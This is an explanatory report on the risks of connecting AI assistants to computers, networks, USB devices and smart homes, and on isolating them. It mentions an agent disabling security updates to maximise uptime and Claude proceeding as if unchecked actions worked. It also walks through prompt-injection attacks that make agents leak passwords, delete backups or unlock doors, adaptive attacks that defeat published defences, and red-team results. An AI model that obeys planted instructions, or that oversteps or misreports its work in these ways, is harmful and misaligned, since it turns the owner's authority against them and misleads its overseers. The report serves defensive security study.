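# Risks of connecting an AI assistant to computers and devices, and how to isolate it

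## How an AI assistant is connected to other machines, and what can go wrong

An AI assistant, often called an "agent" in technical writing, is a program that can take actions through tools as well as answer questions. It is built on a large language model, which is software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as running a command, reading a file, sending a message or switching a device on or off. Through its tools, an assistant can change files on the computer where it runs, log in to other machines on the same network, and operate equipment connected by a USB cable or a smart-home hub.

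The connections that make an AI assistant useful also allow its mistakes, and the commands of anyone who gains control of it, to affect other machines. The potential harm depends largely on the assistant's reach, which is the set of machines, accounts and devices on which it can act, directly or through another machine.

### The working loop

The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the runtime, turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime first gathers the model's input: the request, the earlier conversation, saved notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request to call the weather service. The runtime makes the call and adds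 the result to the input, which the model reads before proposing the next step, writing the figures to a file. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the runtime reaches a preset number of steps. The user then gets a closing message, which may omit most of the steps taken.

Screen control uses the same loop with screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude models, the application sends a screenshot, the model replies with a click at certain coordinates or text to type, and the application performs the action and returns the result. One reply can contain several actions, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, and can therefore complete a whole operation. For this reason, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to make that check before each one.

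In a second method, which OpenAI's developer guide recommends for the GPT-6 Astra model, the model writes a short program that controls the mouse and keyboard, and the application runs it. The program can contain loops and conditions, and anyone asked to approve it has to read code, which is harder than judging one click.

Nothing the model requests happens until the surrounding software executes it, so that software and the operating system beneath it can enforce a firm limit. A rule written in the model's instructions is weaker. Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies such rules, so later text can override them.

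A person doesn't have to start the loop; a scheduled job or an incoming message can also do it. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, an e-mail or a log file, goes into the same list of messages as the owner's instructions, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

The model often runs on its developer's servers rather than on the user's computer. In that case, the assistant sends page text and screenshots to those servers on every turn, and it cannot work without some route to the internet.

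### Kinds of connection

**The same computer.** With a command line, an assistant can do whatever its user account can do, including reading and deleting documents, installing programs and opening network connections. With screen control, it can do what a person at the screen could do, including on websites where the owner is already logged in. The two usually come together, and Anthropic's introductory example turns on screen control, a command line and a file editor in one request.

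The same documentation calls for a sandboxed environment, where the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses a program can use. Developers can also use a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one but has its own operating system kernel. Either measure helps apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it.

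**Remote login and shared folders.** Remote login gives a command line on another machine, usually through SSH, a protocol that accepts a password or a key file. Passwords, keys and tokens that prove the right to use an account or machine are called credentials. If the key file is on the assistant's computer and has no passphrase, the assistant needs only a command line to log in. It then has all the rights of the remote account.

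A shared folder gives the assistant less control but is easier to overlook. It looks like any other folder on the desktop, but deleting a file there removes it for everybody. A program or document saved there may also later run or open on a machine where the assistant has no login.

**USB and serial devices.** A serial link carries a stream of characters between two devices. Many 3D printers receive movement and heating commands this way over USB, and common printer firmware carries out any well-formed command without requiring a password. A USB device also reports its own type when plugged in. It may identify itself as a disk, a keyboard, a network adapter or several of these together, and most computers accept this with little or no checking.

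*HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) lets an assistant operate a second computer without installing anything on it. A small circuit board plugs into the second computer, which recognizes it as a keyboard and mouse, while a video adapter captures the screen. The assistant's computer sends commands to the board over a serial link, and the board turns them into keystrokes and pointer movements. The parts cost less than 30 dollars.

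The target devices did little to block the new keyboard. Mac and Windows machines showed a keyboard set-up window, which Bigham could dismiss or ignore. Android asked for permission to mirror the screen, and the iPhone needed two accessibility settings. The assistants were unreliable. They completed some steps of their tasks and often missed what they were aiming for on large desktop screens. These failures reflect the limits of the models tested, and the same connection would work just as well with a better model.

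Bigham presents the arrangement as useful on locked-down systems that do not allow custom assistant software. This is also a problem for whoever locked them down, because a rule against installing software does not block keyboard input.

**KVM units.** Keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) units are the commercial form of the same idea, and administrators have long used them to work on servers remotely. It's FOSS's *Sipeed's New KVM Wants AI Agents to See and Control Your Screen* describes a crowdfunded model, the NanoKVM-Go, whose functions an assistant can call as tools once the owner turns that option on. Its single USB-C cable carries picture, sound, keyboard and mouse signals, a virtual disk and a virtual network interface. It works when the target's operating system has frozen or has not yet started, and an optional accessory physically presses the power button. These are the maker's specifications,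 not test results, though most are ordinary for KVM units.

A KVM unit is itself a computer. Jeff Geerling tried a NanoKVM, from the same product line as the NanoKVM-Go, and could log in to it as root, the account with full rights, and run commands. The NanoKVM-Go also has its own Wi-Fi and built-in software for access from outside the home. If an owner plugs such a unit into a machine that was kept behind an air gap, meaning it had no network connection to other systems, the air gap is gone, even if the machine's own network settings still show nothing connected.

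A tool server is a program that offers tools to an assistant, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling them. The server may run on the same computer or on someone else's. The MCP specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that the application must obtain the user's explicit consent before calling one. It adds that the protocol cannot enforce its own safety principles, so enforcement depends on how developers build the application.

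Tool labels are a weak point because the server that provides the tools also supplies the labels. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains on its blog that an application may run a tool labelled read-only without asking the user, and ask for confirmation if the label is "destructive". The blog's example of automatic approval assumes a trusted server. Under the specification, applications are to distrust labels from any other server. If an application trusts them anyway, a false label can remove the confirmation request that would have stopped the action.

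A smart-home hub brings lamps, heating, cameras and locks from different makers under one control program. Home Assistant, a widely used one, can act as a tool server. Its documentation page for this feature, *Model Context Protocol*, lists two built-in sets of tools. With the first, an assistant can control only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. With the second, which requires an administrator account, it can manage the hub itself, read every device, log and history, and perform any action.

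On a new installation, the main address offers both sets, plus any that extensions add later, and the read-only option is off. That option has no effect on the separate addresses for individual sets. An assistant that runs in the cloud also needs the hub to be reachable from the internet, so a lock that could previously be controlled only through a hub inside the home can now be reached from outside. Access is broad by default, but the owner can narrow most of it, and some assistants add a check of their own. Claude, for example, asks before using a tool unless the user has chosen always to allow it.

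**Industrial controllers.** Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as pumps, production lines and power equipment. An assistant can reach a controller through the engineering software on a PC, through a tool server, or by sending protocol messages over the network. Some older industrial protocols, such as Modbus, have no built-in check of who sends a command, so a machine that can reach the controller needs little else to operate it.

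If a plant only needs to send measurements out, it can install a data diode, a gateway that lets data pass in only one direction. An assistant on the receiving side can then read the values but cannot send anything back.

### What a cable changes

Someone can unplug a cable and see that the connection has ended, because the link light goes dark, the transfer stops, or the printer disappears from the list of devices. An outsider also needs physical access, or control of a machine already on the network, to use the cable. It is harder to confirm that a radio link is disconnected, and an outsider within range may be able to use it without either kind of access.

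A wired connection does not by itself make the traffic on it trustworthy. When the assistant logs in to a second computer, that computer receives a valid key from a familiar address, and it would receive the same if an attacker were controlling the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers may read, alter, replay or forge messages between parts of an assistant system that use insecure protocols. Wiring reduces the number of people who can attempt this, but a compromised machine on the same switch can still try.

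An ordinary home switch forwards traffic between all its sockets. Keeping machines apart requires network segmentation, which divides a network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule permits it.

Unplugging the cable closes only one route to the connected machine, which may also be reachable over Wi-Fi or through a KVM unit. It does not restore deleted files or make copied passwords secret again. Any job the assistant has already scheduled on that machine will still run on time.

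### An example set-up

In a small home office, for example, an assistant might run on a desktop computer under the owner's everyday account. It can use the command line, control the screen, and access the web and e-mail. The desktop, a second computer, a network storage box and a smart-home hub are all wired to one switch, which connects to the internet through a router. The storage box holds the household's documents and backups, and both computers use the same shared folder on it. A 3D printer is connected to the desktop by USB, and the hub controls the front-door lock by radio.

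| Part | Link | What the assistant can do | What the part checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second computer | Remote login over the switch | Run any command open to that account | A key stored on the desktop |
| Network storage | Shared folder over the switch | Read, change and delete files and backups | A saved password |
| 3D printer | USB serial link | Heat, move, start or stop a print | Nothing |
| Door lock | Hub acting as tool server | Lock and unlock | The hub account's rights |

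Each of these links is ordinary and has a sensible purpose, but together they give a program that reads strangers' e-mail a path to the front door. The program can also reach further than the table shows, because a file left in the shared folder can affect the second computer even after the owner deletes the login key.

### Four sources of harm

Pirch and colleagues treat prompt injection, which gets most of the attention in research, as one form of a wider problem. It helps to distinguish four sources of harm, because a measure against one can be useless against another. These sources can also combine, as when a malicious add-on delivers a planted instruction.

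**Planted instructions.** Prompt injection is text placed in something the assistant reads so that the assistant follows it as an instruction. In the home office, it might be in an e-mail, on a web page or inside an image. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such instructions even against the user's wishes, despite training and additional automatic scanning.

The attacker has no account on any of the machines but can act through the assistant, which has accounts on all of them. Security engineers call an assistant tricked this way a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Researchers commonly measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is met. The two ways of counting can give quite different figures.

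**A malicious or faulty add-on.** Owners extend assistants with tool servers and with "skills", which are written instructions for doing a task, sometimes with programs attached. A harmful program can do damage without deceiving the model. Pirch and colleagues describe a skill that changes where the computer looks for its programs, so that when the assistant calls a trusted tool by name, a substitute runs instead.

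The Australian Signals Directorate says that attackers can publish tools under names close to those of legitimate ones, and that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An add-on can also cause harm by accident, for example if a printer tool confuses two temperature units.

An assistant can also do harm through its own error or overreach, without any attacker. The request may be vague, or the model may reach the goal in a way the owner would have refused. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an assistant that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they force restarts. The assistant can also make simpler mistakes. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking the result. When moving files from the desktop to the storage box, it could delete the originals after a failed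 copy. Filtering out hostile text does not prevent these failures, because hostile text does not cause them.

An attacker can exploit an ordinary software flaw or use a stolen key without giving the model anything to read. The runtime, the hub, the KVM unit and the storage box all run software with bugs. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, keys are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several assistants or protect them poorly, and the thief's actions then appear in the logs under the assistant's trusted identity.

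An outbound allowlist, which restricts a program to contacting only listed network addresses, can make it harder for a hijacked assistant to send the household's documents to a stranger. It doesn't stop a stranger who already has the hub's administrator password from logging in from elsewhere and opening the door.

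## Why a connected assistant can be turned against its owner

The theoretical case for concern has four premises:

1. The assistant reads text that strangers can write, such as e-mails and web pages.
2. The model receives this text and the owner's instructions as one sequence, in which nothing reliably separates the two.
3. The model's output determines which tools the runtime calls.
4. The tools act with the owner's authority.

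If all four premises hold, a stranger who can put text where the assistant will read it may be able to use the owner's authority. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping strangers' e-mail away from the assistant, putting a check between the model and its tools, or giving the tools fewer rights. They cannot change how a language model takes in text, so most of the dispute is about the second premise.

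### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers. The developer's rules, the owner's request and the contents of an e-mail all become tokens in one long sequence, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that at this level there is only a next token, with no distinction between instructions and data. In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

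The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases, because both mix trusted and untrusted content. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. If a website inserts whatever a visitor enters in the surname field directly into a command, a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL can change the command and read or delete the whole database.

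Parameterised queries reliably prevent this in databases. The program sends a fixed command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the slot as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command.

A language model has no such slot. Developers can put markers around an e-mail, train the model to give the owner's instructions priority, or run a detector over incoming text. David C expects some of these measures to make attacks harder, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Some newer designs keep strangers' text away from the component that chooses actions, but they do this by changing the software around the model.

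Instructions and data are also hard to separate in ordinary office work. An owner who asks an assistant to deal with the morning's e-mail wants it to act on some of the requests in it, such as a customer's request for a copy of an invoice. The e-mail is therefore both data and a source of instructions, whereas a surname in a database is only data. Even a model that could always identify who wrote each sentence would still have to judge which requests the owner would want carried out.

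David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He writes that prompt injection "may never" have as complete a remedy as SQL injection. This judgement is based on how present models work, and nobody has proved that a future model could not separate instructions from data.

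### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Security researchers worked on parts of this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. A customer can see wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson's list of possible channels included a file the owner could collect later, a message to another program, the bill for the service, and the load on the computer, which another program could measure.

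A program that called no other program could not leak, but Lampson considered such total isolation impractical. He proposed a more usable rule, which he called transitivity: if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. For example, an assistant might be barred from sending e-mail but allowed to use a web browser. The browser will fetch any address the assistant gives it, including one that contains a password. Limits on the assistant do little here unless they also cover the browser.

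Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and an assistant that saves notes does not meet this condition. He suspected the program's owner, but a planted instruction can come from a stranger who has never dealt with the assistant's developer. The data can leave by the same routes in either case.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They reasoned that a program with few rights can do only limited damage through an accident or error, so the principle applies even without an attacker. Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an assistant that can write to a database.

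Least privilege is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because its owner does not know what tasks will come up next week. The easy solution is to permanently grant every right that any task might need. The assistant can then, for example, open the front door even while it is summarising a newsletter.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended basing access on permission instead of exclusion. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually makes the program refuse something legitimate, and the owner soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to prefer an outbound allowlist to a list of blocked addresses.

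The term "confused deputy" comes from a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

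According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. The compiler was acting for both the company and the user, and had no way to state whose authority it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and conventional access control are fundamentally different.

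The compiler's problem is harder to solve in an assistant. At Tymshare, the statistics file's name was built into the compiler and the output file's name came from the user, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. When a model requests a file deletion, the runtime receives only the request and cannot determine whether the owner's words or a stranger's e-mail led to it. Capabilities can still help if the assistant receives only the one it needs for the current task, because it then has no other authority to misuse.

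Nor does a valid login show which actions the assistant has authority to take, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out.

### Two rules for checking a set-up

In 2025, Willison and Meta each published a short rule for spotting dangerous combinations of access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an assistant has all three, a planted instruction can make it collect private data and send it out. Blocking external communication completely is hard, because an assistant can send data out by loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Willison addresses the rule especially to people who combine tools from different makers, since no maker can protect them from the combination.

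Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an assistant have at most two of the following properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or switching on a heater. If a task needs all of these properties, Meta calls for human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an e-mail assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft.

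The two rules give different answers for events that could happen in the example home office:

| Event | Does the trifecta warn of it? | Does the Rule of Two warn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| A planted e-mail makes the assistant send bank statements to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| A planted e-mail makes it delete the backups | No, because nothing needs to leave the house | Yes |
| A web page makes it heat the 3D printer overnight | No | Only if the owner counts the printer as a sensitive system |
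| With no attacker involved, it deletes originals after a failed copy | No | No |

An attacker can destroy something without an outbound channel, as the loss of Tymshare's billing file showed. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta misses this risk and welcomes Meta's addition of state changes.

The Rule of Two also has a gap. Its original diagram labelled the overlap between any two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison then added a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, saying that untrusted input and the power to change state can be harmful together even without access to sensitive data. The printer is an example. An owner who thinks "sensitive" means passwords and bank statements would let the assistant read web pages and run the printer without supervision, overlooking the danger of an unattended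 heater.

Meta's rule also applies within a single session, a stretch of work that begins with an empty context, but saved notes and shared files can outlast the session. An assistant might read a hostile web page on Monday, with no access to private data, and save a note about it. On Tuesday it could open that note in a session that has private data and e-mail but supposedly no untrusted input. Both sessions satisfy the rule if the owner treats the assistant's own notes as trustworthy.

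Trusted senders are a weak point too, because an attacker may have taken over a friend's account, or the friend may unknowingly forward a hostile document. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an assistant's own mistakes and that a user may confirm an action without checking it. It offers the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Both rules help reject a bad set-up quickly, but passing them is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

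### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

A low success rate can be misleading when an attacker can try many times. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

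1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling that a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, 20 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success.

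Real attempts are not independent. The exact chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that attempt *i* succeeds given that the earlier ones failed. If an attacker repeatedly sends the same e-mail to the same model, each failure makes it more likely that the next copy will fail too. The later probabilities are therefore lower, and the simple formula overstates the risk.

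An attacker who learns from failed attempts can become more likely to succeed on later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point with each further attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with about 10% if the chance on each attempt had stayed at 1%.

There is good evidence that attackers learn this way. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences by repeatedly revising their attacks. Most of those defences had been published with test results in which attacks almost never succeeded.

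The owner can also respond between attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it. If the owner notices and blocks the sender after the fifth message, the other 95 never arrive. Logging helps less if the attacker refines the text on a private copy of the same assistant and sends the owner only the finished version.

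### How far one success reaches

To judge how much damage a successful injection could do, David C advises assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. A graph of the example home office shows how far that access extends. An arrow from X to Y means that whoever controls X can act on Y.

Suppose the owner has used one password for the storage box, the router's settings page and the hub's administrator account. The assistant itself uses an ordinary hub account that can operate the lock. The arrows are then:

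| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Desktop | Command line under the owner's account |
| Desktop | Second computer | Login key |
| Desktop | Storage box | Saved password |
| Desktop | 3D printer | USB cable |
| Desktop | Ordinary hub account | Tool server |
| Desktop | Hub administrator account | Same password as the storage box |
| Desktop | Router settings | Same password as the storage box |
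| Either hub account | Door lock | Hub's radio link |
| Storage box | Second computer | Shared files that someone may open there |

The assistant can reach anything that a chain of arrows leads to from it. That makes eight things: the desktop, then the six places it can act on, and finally the lock.

Suppose the owner changes the passwords for the router and the hub administrator account, and never logs in to either from the desktop, where the assistant could take over an open login. Both arrows disappear, and the number of places within reach falls to six. The assistant can still open the door through the ordinary hub account. If the owner also removes the door lock from that account, the number falls to five.

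If the owner also deletes the second computer's login key, the count stays at five, because that computer can still be reached through the shared folder. To cut it off, the owner must both delete the key and stop using the shared folder there. The exercise is mainly useful for showing which changes reduce the reach and which only remove one of several paths.

Lampson's transitivity rule follows the same logic, since a limit on one program is only as good as the limits on everything it can call. The count is crude because it gives the printer the same weight as the front door, and its arrows show which actions are possible but not how likely they are. Any forgotten password or unknown software flaw would also add arrows that the owner has not drawn.

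### How one failure leads to another

The graph leaves out how a stranger's text becomes an action in the first place. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, divide an assistant system by five boundaries:

- between the user and the assistant;
- between the assistant and its tools;
- between a decision and its execution;
- between one assistant and another;
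- between the whole system and outside content.

In Jing and colleagues' scheme, every connection between components has a contract that sets the trust, authority, capabilities and stored information allowed across it. An e-mail can enter the system without violating the contract, but the assistant violates it if it gives the e-mail more authority than allowed, for example by treating it as an order. The researchers classify a failure by the earliest boundary it violates and treat later violations as the failure spreading.

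In the home office, a stranger's e-mail might ask for a change to a household document. If the assistant treats this as an instruction, a failure starts at the boundary with outside content. The failure crosses the tool boundary when the assistant uses its file tool for a purpose the owner never approved, and the execution boundary when the runtime saves the changed document without a check. If another assistant on the second computer trusts the document because it came from inside the household, the failure has spread between assistants. If either assistant saves the instruction in its notes, it may come back days later looking like something the user wrote.

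A mail filter might have stopped this at the start, but neither the filter nor deleting the e-mail can remove the saved note. Jing and colleagues conclude that a strong defence at one boundary does not make the whole system safe, and that recovery should be a core requirement once a failure reaches memory or shared files. They based their scheme on a survey of research available up to June 2026, in which they found relatively mature tests for attacks through user input and outside content, but less systematic work on execution, communication between assistants, and recovery.

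### Two objections

Organisations give passwords to employees who can be deceived, so it is fair to object to any demand that an assistant be impossible to deceive. But organisations also limit what a deceived employee can do. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two separate keys for important actions, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust would be enough. For example, if a bank requires two people to open a safe-deposit box, fooling one of them is not enough to open it. The comparison with employees therefore supports giving assistants similar limits, which the home office in the example lacks.

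Fooling a model also differs from fooling a person. Many owners use copies of the same model, so an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy can easily try it on the others. An employee who has fallen for a fake invoice will probably be more careful with the next one, but an assistant that starts each session afresh may face the same trick again with no memory of it. One advantage of an assistant is that its runtime can enforce a fixed limit on every action, which no employer can do with an employee.

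The other objection is that better models will solve the problem. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's rule, reports that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed. Meta presents its rule as an interim measure, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues hope that tougher testing will lead to reliable defences. Willison does not expect such defences soon, because the existing ones performed so badly.

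Better models can lower the success rate of a single attempt. But if that rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts instead of 100 still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Owners are also likely to give a more capable assistant more to do, and therefore more access, so each successful attack could do more damage. A better model also offers little protection against a malicious add-on that runs its own program, or an attacker who has stolen the hub's password.

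The 1% used for *p* in the repeated-attempt formula is only an illustration. The real success rate depends on the model, the task, where the assistant finds the planted text, the defences around the assistant and the attacker's effort. Only tests against working assistants can measure it.

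## Controlled attacks on assistants that operate a computer

Researchers measure how often a planted instruction works by attacking an assistant on a test computer that holds nothing of value. They give the assistant an ordinary task, put the instruction somewhere the assistant will read it, and check whether the attack achieved its goal. A good experiment also measures how well the assistant works when nobody attacks it, because an assistant that refused to open any e-mail would resist every attack sent by e-mail but be of little use.

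### One trial from start to finish

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, present VERA, software that generates and runs such trials automatically. Each test case has a goal for the attacker, a starting state for the test environment, and a small program called a verifier that decides whether the attack succeeded. A simplified trial about stealing a password would go like this:

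1. A script fills a test mailbox with ordinary messages, one of which contains a password. The script can recreate the same mailbox for every run.
2. The tester asks the assistant to summarise the morning's e-mail.
3. The assistant calls its mail tool through a gateway that the testers control. The gateway can pass on the true result, add text before or after it, or replace it. In this trial it adds an instruction to send the password to an outside address.
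4. The model reads the result and requests its next action. The runtime carries out the action inside a sandbox, and the gateway records the call.
5. When the assistant has finished, the verifier searches the record and the outgoing mail. It returns 1 if the password went to the outside address and 0 if it did not.

Each run produces a record τ of messages and tool calls and a final state *s*. The verifier *V* uses both to compute the outcome *y* = *V*(τ, *s*), which is either 0 or 1. A run scores 0 if the assistant promises to send the password but no message leaves, and 1 if the password has been sent, even if the assistant's summary looks harmless. A language model writes both the verifier and the set-up script, and a badly written verifier may misjudge its case on every run.

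VERA also runs a version of each case without the hostile content, which shows whether the assistant can do the ordinary task.

Testers then combine the outcomes in one of two ways. Suppose they run *m* attempts in each of *N* scenarios, and *y*ᵢⱼ is the outcome of attempt *j* in scenario *i*. The attack success rate per attempt is:

(sum of all *y*ᵢⱼ) / (*N* × *m*)

The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. It describes a persistent attacker, while the rate per attempt describes an attacker with one chance. If an attacker makes 200 attempts in each scenario and succeeds once in each, the rate per attempt is 0.5% and the rate per scenario is 100%.

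### Early benchmarks

AgentDojo, released in 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind. VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison of developers' safety documents lists AgentDojo's 97 tasks as the injection test for Meta's Llama models. In 2024, Zhang, Yu and Yang reported that assistants controlling a screen clicked on hostile pop-up windows in their tests 86% of the time on average.

Fixed benchmarks like AgentDojo become less informative as models improve. Anthropic says its models have reached the top of the scale on most public ones. These benchmarks also contain only known attacks, and a developer can prepare a model for those without making it resistant to new ones.

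A test is harder for an assistant to pass when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the AI security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate within a hundred attempts would have been about 99%, so some targets resisted repeated attacks.

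### Results for coding, screen control and browsing

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives separate results for coding, screen control and browsing. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts, generated the attacks for coding and screen control, while professional testers wrote those for browsing.

Anthropic ran the tests with and without added safeguards. In the coding and screen-control tests, the safeguards were "probes", which inspect whatever a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browsing tests, Anthropic used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier, a program that blocks actions it labels dangerous.

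The percentages below are shares of attempts, and the numbers in brackets are counts of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the figures are for models that reasoned at length before acting.

| Setting | Size of test | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
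| Screen control | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, but attack success rates varied widely between scenarios. In screen control, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5%. An owner whose daily use resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the average.

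Comparing the rows is also a poor way to judge which setting is safest, because they differ in scenarios, attackers and number of attempts, and the browsing row has the strongest safeguards. The July tables do not include success rates on ordinary tasks, so they do not show how often the probes or the classifier would interrupt legitimate work.

Older models did worse. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that 12.0% of single attack attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, when it controlled a screen. In browsing, attacks succeeded in 55.41% of test environments without safeguards and 4.05% with them. The summary is inconsistent about another benchmark, so these figures call for some caution, but they fit Anthropic's claim that the next model, Sonnet 5, improved especially at resisting prompt injection. In the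 July tests, 2.25% of screen-control attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded, and attacks worked in 9 of the 129 browsing scenarios without safeguards.

Claude Opus 4.6, also from February, resisted attacks poorly when controlling a screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of screen-control scenarios in the July tests. If Anthropic counted the same way in February, all 200 attempts failed in six scenarios with safeguards, only three more than without them.

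In coding, by contrast, none of the attacks on Opus 4.6 worked. But in July, Shade hijacked the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. Either Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable or the test had become harder.

### How much a change of test can alter the result

Opus 5 did worse in the September figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 2.68% of attack attempts against Opus 5 in coding succeeded, nearly five times the July rate. At least one attempt succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 13. With probes, 0.39% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 scenarios.

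In the changed test, a safety classifier passed some requests to Opus 4.8 when it detected possible hacking or dangerous biology, as it can in the finished products. This may explain part of the increase, since Opus 4.8 had a higher attack rate in July. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Opus 4.8 did about as well as Fable 5.1 when substituted for it on a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

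Gray Swan also found that some runs labelled "without thinking" in the coding tests for earlier system cards had allowed the Claude 5 models to reason before acting. The figures in the table above are from runs labelled "with thinking", so this error does not affect them.

Attackers' success against Fable 5.1 depended heavily on the method of attack. On the benchmark, which draws on attacks from public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in coding 0.3% of the time. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its coding attempts against the same model, and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scenarios, but Shade had practised on its scenarios against earlier Claude models, while the benchmark's attacks were fixed texts.

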